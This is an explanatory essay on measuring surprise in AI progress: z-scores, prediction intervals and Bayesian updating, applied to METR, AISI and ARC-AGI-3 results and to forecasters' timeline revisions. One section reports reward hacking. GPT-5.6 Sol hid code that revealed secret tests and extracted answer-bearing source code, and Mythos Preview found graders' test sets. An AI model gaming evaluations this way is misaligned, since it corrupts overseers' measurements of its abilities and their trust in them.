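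The most direct evidence on automation comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this share very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

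On those central figures, removing the AI's contribution to the acceleration would cut Anthropic's pace from 2 to 1.2, a loss of 40%. Cotra's test concerns the loss from removing the people instead. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and that fully autonomous contributions were still the smaller part, though there were signs that these would soon matter more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's reaction that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A company can cross that threshold while still depending on its staff for nearly all its progress.

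## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: when the surprise depends on the yardstick

Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and Anthropic's next big release, Claude Mythos Preview, reached it. When Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026, some readers saw a break with the past and others saw a model near trend, and both sides had a measurement to support their view. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and GPT-6 Astra in September each got very different scores on a single test, depending on how the testers counted successes or what software they put around the model.

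### Was Mythos Preview above trend?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on hacking tasks, usually at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends. This is closer to one surprise than two, because if the trends start from about the same recent horizon, any model that beats the faster one also beats the slower one.

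AISI plots the models' horizons on a graph without stating them as numbers, so we can't calculate a z-score. The numbers would mean little anyway, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Its data are good evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend, but they barely limit how far above it could be.

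Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a graph by Ramez Naam and replied that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, built mostly from internal benchmarks, the model appeared to be above the earlier trend, though with large error bars. METR estimated that the model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

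### A trend line and the next model

To put a number on "above trend" we need a trend and the scatter of past models around it. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, lists METR's horizons and release dates for 19 models. Twelve of them, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Opus 4.6, set a new record when they came out. A straight line through the logarithms of those twelve horizons gives a doubling time of 105 days. Individual models lie above or below the line by about 0.34 doublings, or a factor of 1.27. (These figures and the intervals below are calculated from his table.)

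Two different intervals go with such a line. A confidence interval for the trend shows how uncertain we are about where the line runs. A prediction interval shows where the next model is likely to land, so it must also include the scatter of single models around the line. The variances are

variance of the line = s² × (1/n + d² ÷ Q)

variance of the next model = s² × (1 + 1/n + d² ÷ Q)

where s is the scatter, n is the number of models, d is the distance of the new release date from the average release date, and Q is the sum of the squared distances of the n past dates from that average. The extra 1 in the second formula stands for the new model's own scatter. With more data, the first variance shrinks towards zero, but the second never falls below s². Anyone who divides by the uncertainty of the line will therefore find, once there is enough data, that almost every model is astonishing.

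Opus 4.6 shows the difference because METR gave it an actual number. The line through the eleven earlier record-holders predicts 8.7 hours for its release date, and METR measured 12.0 hours. Dividing the gap by the uncertainty of the line gives a z-score of 2.3, which many people would call statistically significant. Dividing it by the uncertainty of a prediction gives 1.2, which is an ordinary error.

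For Mythos Preview, the trend line through all twelve points predicts 14 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the line runs from 10.5 to 19 hours, and the 95% prediction interval from 8 to 26 hours. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would be unremarkable by either interval. The choice between them would matter a lot for a horizon of 55 hours, the upper end of METR's interval, which would be ten standard errors above the line but only five prediction errors.

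Donahue published a forecast for Mythos Preview on the day of its release, before METR had tested it. He fitted METR's horizons to models' overall scores on other benchmarks, rather than to dates, and his preferred fit gave about 16 hours. When he repeatedly refitted the line to a random 60% of the models, 90% of the predictions fell between 14.5 and 21.5 hours. That range shows how much the line moves but leaves out how far individual models fall from it. His method put Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours, a quarter below the real figure, even though that model was included in the fit. The same error on Mythos Preview would mean a horizon of about 21 hours, near the top of the range. He also tried other curves, which gave predictions from 7.7 to 27 hours, and this wider range is probably a better measure of his uncertainty.

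AISI's own check has the same limitation. The 4.7-month doubling time AISI reports stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so no one model determines the trend. But the check doesn't measure how far from the trend a new model might fall.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is decent evidence that the pace increased, because the whole interval lies above 1. But the interval is for the trend, so it is the wrong one for deciding whether a single model's score was a surprise.

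### How to score "at least 16 hours"

Statisticians call a result like METR's censored: we know that it lies above a limit, but not where. A z-score needs a single outcome, so a censored result doesn't have one. Surprisal still works, because "at least 16 hours" is an event to which any full forecast distribution gives a probability:

surprisal of "at least c" = −log₂ P(outcome ≥ c)

The trend forecast above gives a 33% probability of 16 hours or more (1.6 bits of surprisal). It uses Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom because only twelve models determine the line. Cotra's slower path from January implies 8.2 hours for 7 April. If her uncertainty came from monthly shocks, the probability of 16 hours or more was 2.4% (5.4 bits), or 13% (3.0 bits) after allowing for METR's measurement error. These calculated probabilities are for METR's estimate reaching 16 hours. The true horizon could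 be lower, since METR's interval starts at 8.5 hours.

Treating the lower bound of 16 hours as a point estimate makes Donahue's forecast look almost perfect, but the bound would be the same if the true figure were 50 hours. A forecaster with a median of 16 hours gives "at least 16" a probability of one half, so the surprisal is one bit however wide the forecast. A lower bound also can't penalise a forecast for being too high. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put Mythos Preview at 87 hours, and anyone who believed that would have been practically certain of 16 or more, so their surprisal would have been near zero.

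Having only a lower bound also limits how far anyone should update. "At least 16 hours" had a probability of 0.33 under the trend and can't have a probability above 1 under any rival hypothesis, so it can favour a rival by a Bayes factor of at most 3. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% prior to Mythos Preview having jumped to around 40 hours (both numbers are invented), with the same scatter as the trend. The bound raises her belief in the jump to 25%. If METR's tasks had been long enough to measure a horizon of exactly 40 hours, the Bayes factor would have been about 140 and her belief would have risen to 94%.

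When a model nears the top of a test, a stricter success threshold can sometimes recover part of the surprise. Marcus pointed out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room at an 80% success rate. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. If AISI used roughly the record-holders in Donahue's table since late 2024, that small shift puts Mythos Preview about 0.6 doublings above the trend, or at 1.5 times the expected horizon. Past 80% horizons in the table scatter by about 0.5 doublings, so the z-score is about 0.9. This reconstruction is rough, and rounding in AISI's two figures alone allows a z-score anywhere from 0.5 to 1.4, but even 1.4 is a modest surprise.

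### Choosing the most striking index

The findings for Mythos Preview can now stand side by side.

| Yardstick | Finding | Measured surprise |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, 80% success | Well above both earlier trends | Horizon shown only on a graph |
| Anthropic's own capabilities index | Above trend, with large error bars | Trend and scatter not stated |
| METR, 50% success | At least 16 hours, 14 expected | 1.6 bits |
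| METR, 80% success | About 1.5 times the expected horizon | z-score of about 0.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Near trend, according to Marcus | Trend and scatter not stated |

A reader who wants a dramatic story will quote the first row. To see how much that choice can distort, suppose there are k yardsticks, and that on each of them a model on trend has a probability q of doing at least as well as the most striking result that somebody found. If the yardsticks are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces such a result is

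1 − (1 − q)^k

and whether or not they are independent, it is never more than k × q. Picking the best of k results after the fact can therefore inflate surprisal by up to log₂ k bits. For example, a z-score of 2.5 or more has a probability of 0.6%, or 7.3 bits. As the highest of ten independent z-scores it has a probability of 6%, or 4.1 bits. With ten yardsticks, the highest z-score averages about 1.5 even when the model is exactly on trend. The inflation is smaller when the yardsticks overlap, as the two METR rows do.

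Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. With five independent yardsticks and a model that is on trend, there is a 91% chance that at least one z-score lies within half a standard deviation of zero, so finding one index on which a model looks ordinary means little by itself. Marcus does have a reason to prefer Epoch's index whatever the result, because it covers more than software. AISI didn't choose its suite to fit the result either, since it had been tracking the same one for months before Mythos Preview arrived. Most of the selection happens afterwards, when people decide which graph to share. A forecaster can guard against this by naming the yardstick in the question or by scoring every yardstick she had in mind.

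The choice of models matters as well as the choice of index. thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged pace, but he thinks that reading is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot check some of this, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

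Disagreement between yardsticks can also be evidence of where AI is improving. If it is improving mainly at work that a computer can check, we should expect large surprises in hacking and programming and smaller ones on broader measures. If it were improving equally at everything, large surprises on some indices and none on others would have to be luck. Marcus favours the first explanation, and METR's latest tests give it some support. METR has added much longer tasks to its suite, along with more open-ended ones that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said these results didn't surprise him. Progress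 on the checkable tasks continued exponentially.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

METR (2026) got three answers from a single test of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. In April, Donahue had noted that Mythos Preview found graders' test sets in Anthropic's trials, and warned that such behaviour could inflate a time horizon.

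METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting such attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but the interval becomes extremely wide because this removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

The table compares these figures with two forecasts. The first is the lognormal fitted to Cotra's January forecast (median 24 hours, log standard deviation 0.58), which is only an illustration because she was forecasting the end of the year. The second is the trend line from Donahue's table, extended to 26 June. It also happens to give 24 hours, but for a date half a year earlier than Cotra's. All the z-scores are calculated.

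| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | z-score, year-end forecast | z-score, June trend | z-score, June trend with METR's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | −1.3 | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – | Above 4.2 | Above 8.5 | – |

Sol was either a disappointment or the greatest surprise in the measure's history, depending on the rule. The last column adds the error implied by METR's intervals to the uncertainty of the forecast. This somewhat overstates the noise, since the scatter of past models already includes some measurement error, but it shows how little can be learned from the 71 hours. With measurement this imprecise, a result three times the expected one is less than one standard deviation away.

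More tests under the same rule would not settle which row is right, because the rows measure different things. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting every one as a success overstates it, because that assumes the model could always have solved the task honestly. Its ability without cheating should lie somewhere between 11 and 270 hours, a range of more than four doublings.

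METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. In the normal model, this amounts to giving its own measurement a gain close to zero.

### A formula for doubtful measurements

METR's decision was a judgement, but the reasoning behind it can be written down. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability v to a measurement being sound. If it is sound, each hypothesis h gives the result a likelihood f(h). If it is unsound, the result has a probability u that is the same under every hypothesis, because it now reflects leaked answers or a broken marking script instead of the thing she wants to know. The likelihood she should use is a mixture:

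likelihood(h) = v × f(h) + (1 − v) × u

Let p be the probability that she would have given the result if she had been sure that the measurement was sound. By Bayes' theorem, once she has seen the result, her probability that it is sound is

w = v × p ÷ [v × p + (1 − v) × u]

and her new belief in each hypothesis is

posterior(h) = w × (posterior if certainly sound) + (1 − w) × prior(h)

So she moves a fraction w of the way from her old belief to the belief that a trustworthy measurement would have justified. Her Bayesian surprise is then at most w times what it would have been, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is convex. If she moves halfway, for example, her surprise is less than half as large.

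The table applies this to the invented benchmark introduced at the start, where a score of 75% raised the belief in "fast" progress from 0.20 to 0.84. All figures after the first two columns are calculated.

| Chance beforehand that the score is sound (v) | Probability of this score band if unsound (u) | Chance afterwards that it is sound (w) | Surprisal (bits) | Belief in "fast" afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Remaining surprisal (bits) |
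|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 4.32 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 2.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4.32 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.32 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 3.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 3.64 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 3.28 |

In the second and third rows an unsound test produces this score band exactly as often as the forecaster expected a sound one to. The surprisal stays at 4.32 bits, and every bit that the update loses turns up as remaining surprisal. In the fourth row an unsound test makes the score four times as likely as that. The result is then less surprising overall, and it also makes her suspicious, taking her confidence in the test from 80% to 50%. (If an unsound test would almost always have produced the score, the surprisal can fall so far that the remaining surprisal falls with it.)

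She does learn something in the fourth row, but it is about the test. As in the invented example of leaked test problems, her total Bayesian surprise rises when her hypotheses include whether the test is sound or unsound, here from 0.36 to 1.0 bits.

The formula gives Sol's reading of over 270 hours almost no weight. Suppose that before the test, an observer thought there was a 5% chance that Sol's true horizon was that long. A sound test would produce this reading with probability 0.8 if the horizon was that long and 0.001 if the model was on trend, so a sound reading would raise her belief from 5% to 98%. But METR had caught the model cheating, and this reading counts the cheating as success. Suppose, then, that she gives the reading only a 10% chance of being sound, and thinks cheating would produce such a figure half the time whatever the model's honest ability. Then w is 0.009, and her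 belief rises from 5% to only 5.8%. These inputs are invented, but they would have to be very different to make the reading persuasive.

The formula assumes that an unsound measurement carries no information, which is a little too strong, because finding a hidden test suite may take some skill. A forecaster who thinks it does can let u differ between hypotheses, but then has to specify by how much.

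### GPT-6 Astra under two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules by experimenting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has a standard harness that is the same for every developer. In it, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, so 62.7%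 is the like-for-like score.

Both scores may be valid for their own setups, and no one cheated. But it is a mistake to take the forecast or the earlier score from one setup and the result from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% score spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison.

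Comparing Sol's score in the standard harness with Astra's in the richer setup suggests a rise of 92 percentage points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. In the standard harness alone, the rise was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points are the difference between Astra's scores in the two setups, but the rise may be larger than 55 points if both models use the richer one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol, using settings that also retain reasoning and condense long histories. If that tripling applies to the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, and Astra's 99.9% would be a rise of 77 points. The richer setup exaggerates the rise only when just one of the models uses it. Because of OpenAI's post, a careful forecaster knew by September that the setup could change scores by a factor of three.

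In mid-June, the Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance to a verified score of 50% before 2027. Astra passed that mark in both setups, a result with a surprisal of 0.9 bits, slightly less than a coin flip. In spring, another Manifold market, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, gave a 16% chance to a model matching the human baseline, which ARC Prize sets at 100%. Whether Astra matched people depends on the yardstick. Its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both below the baseline, but with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The surprisal would be 2.6 bits if the market's creator accepted that as matching people, and will be 0.25 bits if the year ends with a "no". Both markets use play money and had few traders, so they are weak records of what anyone believed.

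ARC Prize also changed the scoring rules after trading had begun. It originally compared models with the second-best human on each level, but in April it switched to the median human and allowed scores above 100% on single levels. The net effect was only about half a percentage point, but one trader sold a position because of the change, and the creator of the 50% market complained that people had bet on the old rules.

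A commenter on the human-baseline market expected a score between 4% and 25% by the end of the year. The commenter gave no probability, but if we treat this range as an 80% interval and use a normal curve on the log-odds scale, a score of 62.7% has a z-score of 3.3 and a score of 99.9% has a z-score of 11. The commenter had complained that the test allowed no special harness, so the forecast was evidently about the standard setup, and 3.3 is the fair z-score to use.

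A second problem with the z-score of 11 is that the log-odds scale greatly stretches differences near the ceiling. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at the "high" setting for reasoning effort and 98.6% at "max". Those two runs have z-scores of 11.1 and 7.9 on the log-odds scale, but 10.4 and 10.3 on the percentage scale. The 1.3-point gap between them may be due to chance, yet it adds more than three standard deviations on the log-odds scale. The 99.9% was also the best score from six effort settings, so using it is another case of picking the most striking result.

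Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person would. Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. ARC Prize acknowledges that it was wrong and calls the model a "step-function change", though not artificial general intelligence. It never assigned a probability to its expectation, so we can't calculate how surprising the failure was in bits.

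## Successive releases in 2025 and 2026: how repeated surprises add up, and how far timelines moved

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above what Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected. He treated this as weak evidence, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. He changed his mind more when Opus 4.6, and probably Codex 5.3 and 5.4, beat the expectations he had formed after seeing the first two. By March 2026 he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%, which implies a Bayes factor of 2.0 and a Bayesian surprise of 0.06 bits (both calculated).

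### Adding up several releases

The normal model can show how small surprises accumulate. Suppose a forecaster believes that a capability index rises by 15 points a year, with a standard deviation t of 3 points. Each release gives her a noisy measurement of that pace, with an error variance s² ten times as large as t². If the errors are independent, averaging n releases divides the error variance by n, so the gain is

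K = t² ÷ (t² + s²/n) = n·t² ÷ (n·t² + s²)

In the table, every release implies a pace of 25 points a year. The inputs are invented, and the results are calculated from them. The last column assumes that half of the error variance is common to all releases.

| Releases so far | Gain | Her estimate of the pace | Bayesian surprise since the start (bits) | Gain if half the error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
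| 1 | 0.09 | 15.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 17.3 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

The first release is one standard deviation above the forecaster's prediction, and she hardly reacts. After three such releases, the total change in her belief, measured in bits, is more than six times the change after one.

This matches only part of Greenblatt's account, because in this model the second release moves her estimate slightly less than the first (by 0.8 points instead of 0.9). A second surprise can count for more when the forecaster is choosing between distinct explanations. Suppose she gives a 10% prior to "the pace has sped up". A release above expectations has a probability of 0.6 if it has and 0.2 if it hasn't. The first such release takes her belief in a speed-up from 10% to 25%, the second to 50% and the third to 75%. The second adds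 25 percentage points where the first added 15, although it is less surprising (1.7 bits of surprisal against 2.1), because she had already begun to expect it. (These numbers are also invented.)

Both calculations assume that each release brings independent evidence. If half of the error variance is shared, the gain after ten releases is 0.15 instead of 0.50, and no number of releases can raise it above 0.17 (last column of the table). A flawed test suite can cause shared error. METR, for example, probably overestimates how long its longest tasks take, which inflates the score of every model strong enough to solve them. A flaw that raised all scores equally would not affect the growth rate, so the harmful flaws are those whose effect grows as models improve. Greenblatt's surprises came from two companies' releases and partly from his own use of the models, so a shared error is less likely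 but still possible.

A release can also raise the level of AI capabilities without changing the pace of progress. Claude Mythos Preview may have done this. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, it seemed to bring six months of progress in three. A permanent doubling of the pace would halve the time left until any later milestone, for example from six years to three, while a single jump would bring that milestone only three months closer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, favoured the single jump because progress seemed to return to its old rate over the next two months. He thinks Anthropic had trained an unusually large model earlier than past trends would have predicted. He admitted that two data points couldn't settle the matter, and METR's later estimate of a faster rise in the index since October 2025 counts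 against his explanation.

### What moved the forecasts

Greenblatt gives several reasons for his revision besides the two rounds of surprising models. He had seen AI agents complete very large software projects, he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and he now thought better supporting software would make existing models considerably more useful. He had also expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times those on METR's suite, and now thought the ratio was about 20. Against this, he found the models' judgement still poor and improving more slowly than their other abilities.

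So we can't attribute the whole Bayes factor of 2.0 to the releases. Greenblatt also calls his numbers unstable, and says a week of further thought moved him somewhat towards later dates. His 30% figure is for an easier milestone, at which a company would do better to fire its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing that 30% with his earlier 15% would mix a change of definition with a change of belief.

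AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows the same problem more clearly. Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between the end of December 2025 and early April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

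New results were one cause, since the team added data for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the team also switched to METR's new task suite. For both reasons, and after a fresh look at older data, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

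That last change reduces the number of doublings required by log₂ 3, or about 1.6. At four months per doubling, it brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of Kokotajlo's total shift. This assumes steady exponential growth. If growth accelerates, the last doublings take less time and the share is smaller. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through his lower requirement. This can be legitimate if he learned something from the quality of its work that the horizon didn't capture, but the two effects are hard to separate.

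In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again, along with a new method. The team now relied most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, thought that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder when the factor reached 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of about May 2028, almost the same as in April. He was struck that three methods gave basically the same answer, though the team concedes that it may have chosen inputs that suited its existing views.

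They also changed what they were forecasting. Their dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Previously, they hadn't settled on this and had made different assumptions. A reader who asked whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the forecast was told that it hadn't, because their model already allows for a series of ever stronger systems. On 24 November 2026, AI Futures Project listed no later timelines update.

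The longer history in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that arguments often move forecasts without a new AI release. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly after correcting errors in the team's forecasting model, and to 2035 in November because of intermediate results from the next forecasting model.

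Surveys of larger groups show smaller movements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 panelists' forecasts from summer 2025 with their forecasts from April and May 2026. The panelists predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. About three quarters of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

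| Forecaster | Belief | Before | After | Causes other than new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | About 26% | Expected growth in computing power |
| Kokotajlo | Median for an automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New test suite, lower required horizon |
| Lifland | Median for an automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | New test suite, re-analysis of old data |
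| Wiblin | Arrival of AGI | View in January 2026 | About one year sooner | Withdrew part of an argument about running costs |
| Panel, experts | Average level of impact by 2040 | 7.86 | 8.06 | None reported |
| Panel, superforecasters | Average level of impact by 2040 | 7.50 | 7.89 | None reported |

The same survey gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute reports no previous medians for that question, so these dates don't show whether timelines moved.

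### Conservation of expected evidence

If a forecaster updates correctly, her current belief equals the average of the beliefs she might hold after the next result, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is. If she expects her belief to move in a particular direction on average, she should make that revision now. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

The rule holds for the invented benchmark, where the prior for "fast" progress is 0.20. The table shows how belief changes for each score band, and its last two columns are needed for a test based on the same rule. All figures are calculated from the original likelihoods.

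| Score band | Forecast probability | Belief in "fast" afterwards | Change | Change squared | Uncertainty left, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| 40–50% | 0.42 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 50–60% | 0.26 | 0.23 | +0.03 | 0.001 | 0.178 |
| 60–70% | 0.10 | 0.68 | +0.48 | 0.230 | 0.218 |
| 70–80% | 0.05 | 0.84 | +0.64 | 0.410 | 0.134 |
| Weighted average | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.103 |

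The average change is zero, but she can still predict the likely direction. Her belief has a 59% chance of falling, by about 15 percentage points on average, and a 41% chance of rising, by about 21. A forecast that usually drifts one way is therefore no sign of irrationality, provided that the rarer moves the other way are large enough to balance it.

The rule also limits how confident someone can be that their estimate will later change by a given amount. When Greenblatt's estimate was 15%, he could consistently have assigned at most a 58% chance (15 ÷ 26) to it ever reaching 26%.

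### A test that needs only the beliefs

To judge whether somebody's beliefs move too much or too little, we would normally have to know how informative each piece of news was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, avoid this by comparing two quantities that they calculate from the beliefs alone. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For anyone who updates correctly,

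expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

In the example, the uncertainty starts at 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and falls to an average of 0.103. The reduction of 0.057 equals the average squared change.

To prove this, suppose the belief goes from p₀ to p₁. Movement minus uncertainty reduction then simplifies to (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁), which averages zero because the average of p₁ is p₀. Once the forecaster learns the answer, no uncertainty is left, so her total movement should average p₀(1 − p₀), whatever kind of news she received.

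We can try this on Manifold's market for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, with prices of 40%, 69%, 85%, 45% and finally 100%. The squared changes add up to 0.57, while the expected total from a start at 40% is 0.24. This excess doesn't establish overreaction. Movement can't be negative, so even with perfectly rational beliefs, a total of 0.57 or more can have a probability of up to 0.24 ÷ 0.57, or 42%. Choosing the market's highest price afterwards also inflates the total. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a belief that starts at one half, movement above 2.69 on a single question would be enough to reject rational updating at the usual 5% level.

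Greenblatt's revision from 15% to 26% has a movement of 0.012. Starting from 15%, he should expect a total movement of 0.13 by the time he knows the answer, so this revision is about a tenth of that total. His uncertainty also rose, from 0.13 to 0.19, because the news contradicted a fairly confident belief. This can happen because uncertainty has to fall only on average. AI Futures Project gave a similar answer when a reader asked whether another year of data would make the team more certain about the automated coder. They expected their uncertainty to fall, but said it could easily rise, particularly if the data pointed to later dates.

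We can also use the condition on averages to work out how often to expect small revisions. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, calculates that a belief that starts at 50% and moves only in steps of one percentage point takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach certainty, or 25 if the steps are ten points. One reply points out that both numbers depend on the evidence arriving in equal pieces. If nothing happens for years and then one event decides the question, a rational forecaster makes hardly any revisions of a full point. Major AI releases arrive somewhere between these extremes, so a forecaster who makes a few large jumps a year isn't necessarily making a mistake.

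The test works badly for dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when someone reports only the expected value of a quantity, any sequence of values can be rational, because the possible outcomes might be spread very widely. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November. The squares of those two 20-year moves add up to 800, which is modest for a forecast with a standard deviation of 60 years (a variance of 3,600) but far too much for one with a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100). To check a series of dates, we also need the spread of the forecast at each point, which forecasters rarely publish.

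### Several surprises in the same direction

Forecasters who react too little to new information keep being wrong in the same direction. Augenblick and Rabin show that their beliefs also move too little for the amount of uncertainty resolved, while the beliefs of forecasters who overreact or neglect their priors move too much. When they applied their test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found about 20% too much movement. Forecasters therefore do not generally react too little, though they may do so with AI.

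Three results in a row above a forecaster's median are weak evidence of under-reaction. If her medians are right, each result has an even chance of being higher, so three in a row have a probability of 1 in 8. If an under-reacting forecaster would be too low 80% of the time, the probability is 0.51. The Bayes factor is then 4.1, which would raise a 50% suspicion of under-reaction to 80%. But if one acceleration in the field caused all three results, they amount to little more than a single observation. The Bayes factor is then only about 1.6 and the suspicion rises to 62%. (The 80% is invented.)

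A long run of surprises doesn't prove that someone updated badly. In the table of successive releases, the forecaster follows Bayes' theorem exactly, but after three releases she estimates the pace at 17.3 points a year. If the true pace is 25, the next release will probably surprise her again. Her prior was too low and too narrow, so even correct updating is slow. To separate a poor prior from poor updating, we would need many unrelated questions, because errors in the priors should then go both ways. AI benchmarks are too closely related for that.

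Augenblick and Rabin point out that a single sequence of very small movements is not enough to reject rational updating either, because the forecaster may have received little information. They recommend a total movement of at least 3 for a test that pools many revisions. Reaching that total would take about 250 revisions the size of Greenblatt's.

Published forecast histories include both repeated moves in the same direction and reversals. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which is consistent with under-reaction. It then moved later twice before moving earlier again in 2026. Steinhardt's forecasts for the second year of his contest were much better than those for the first, so at least some people correct a large error quickly.

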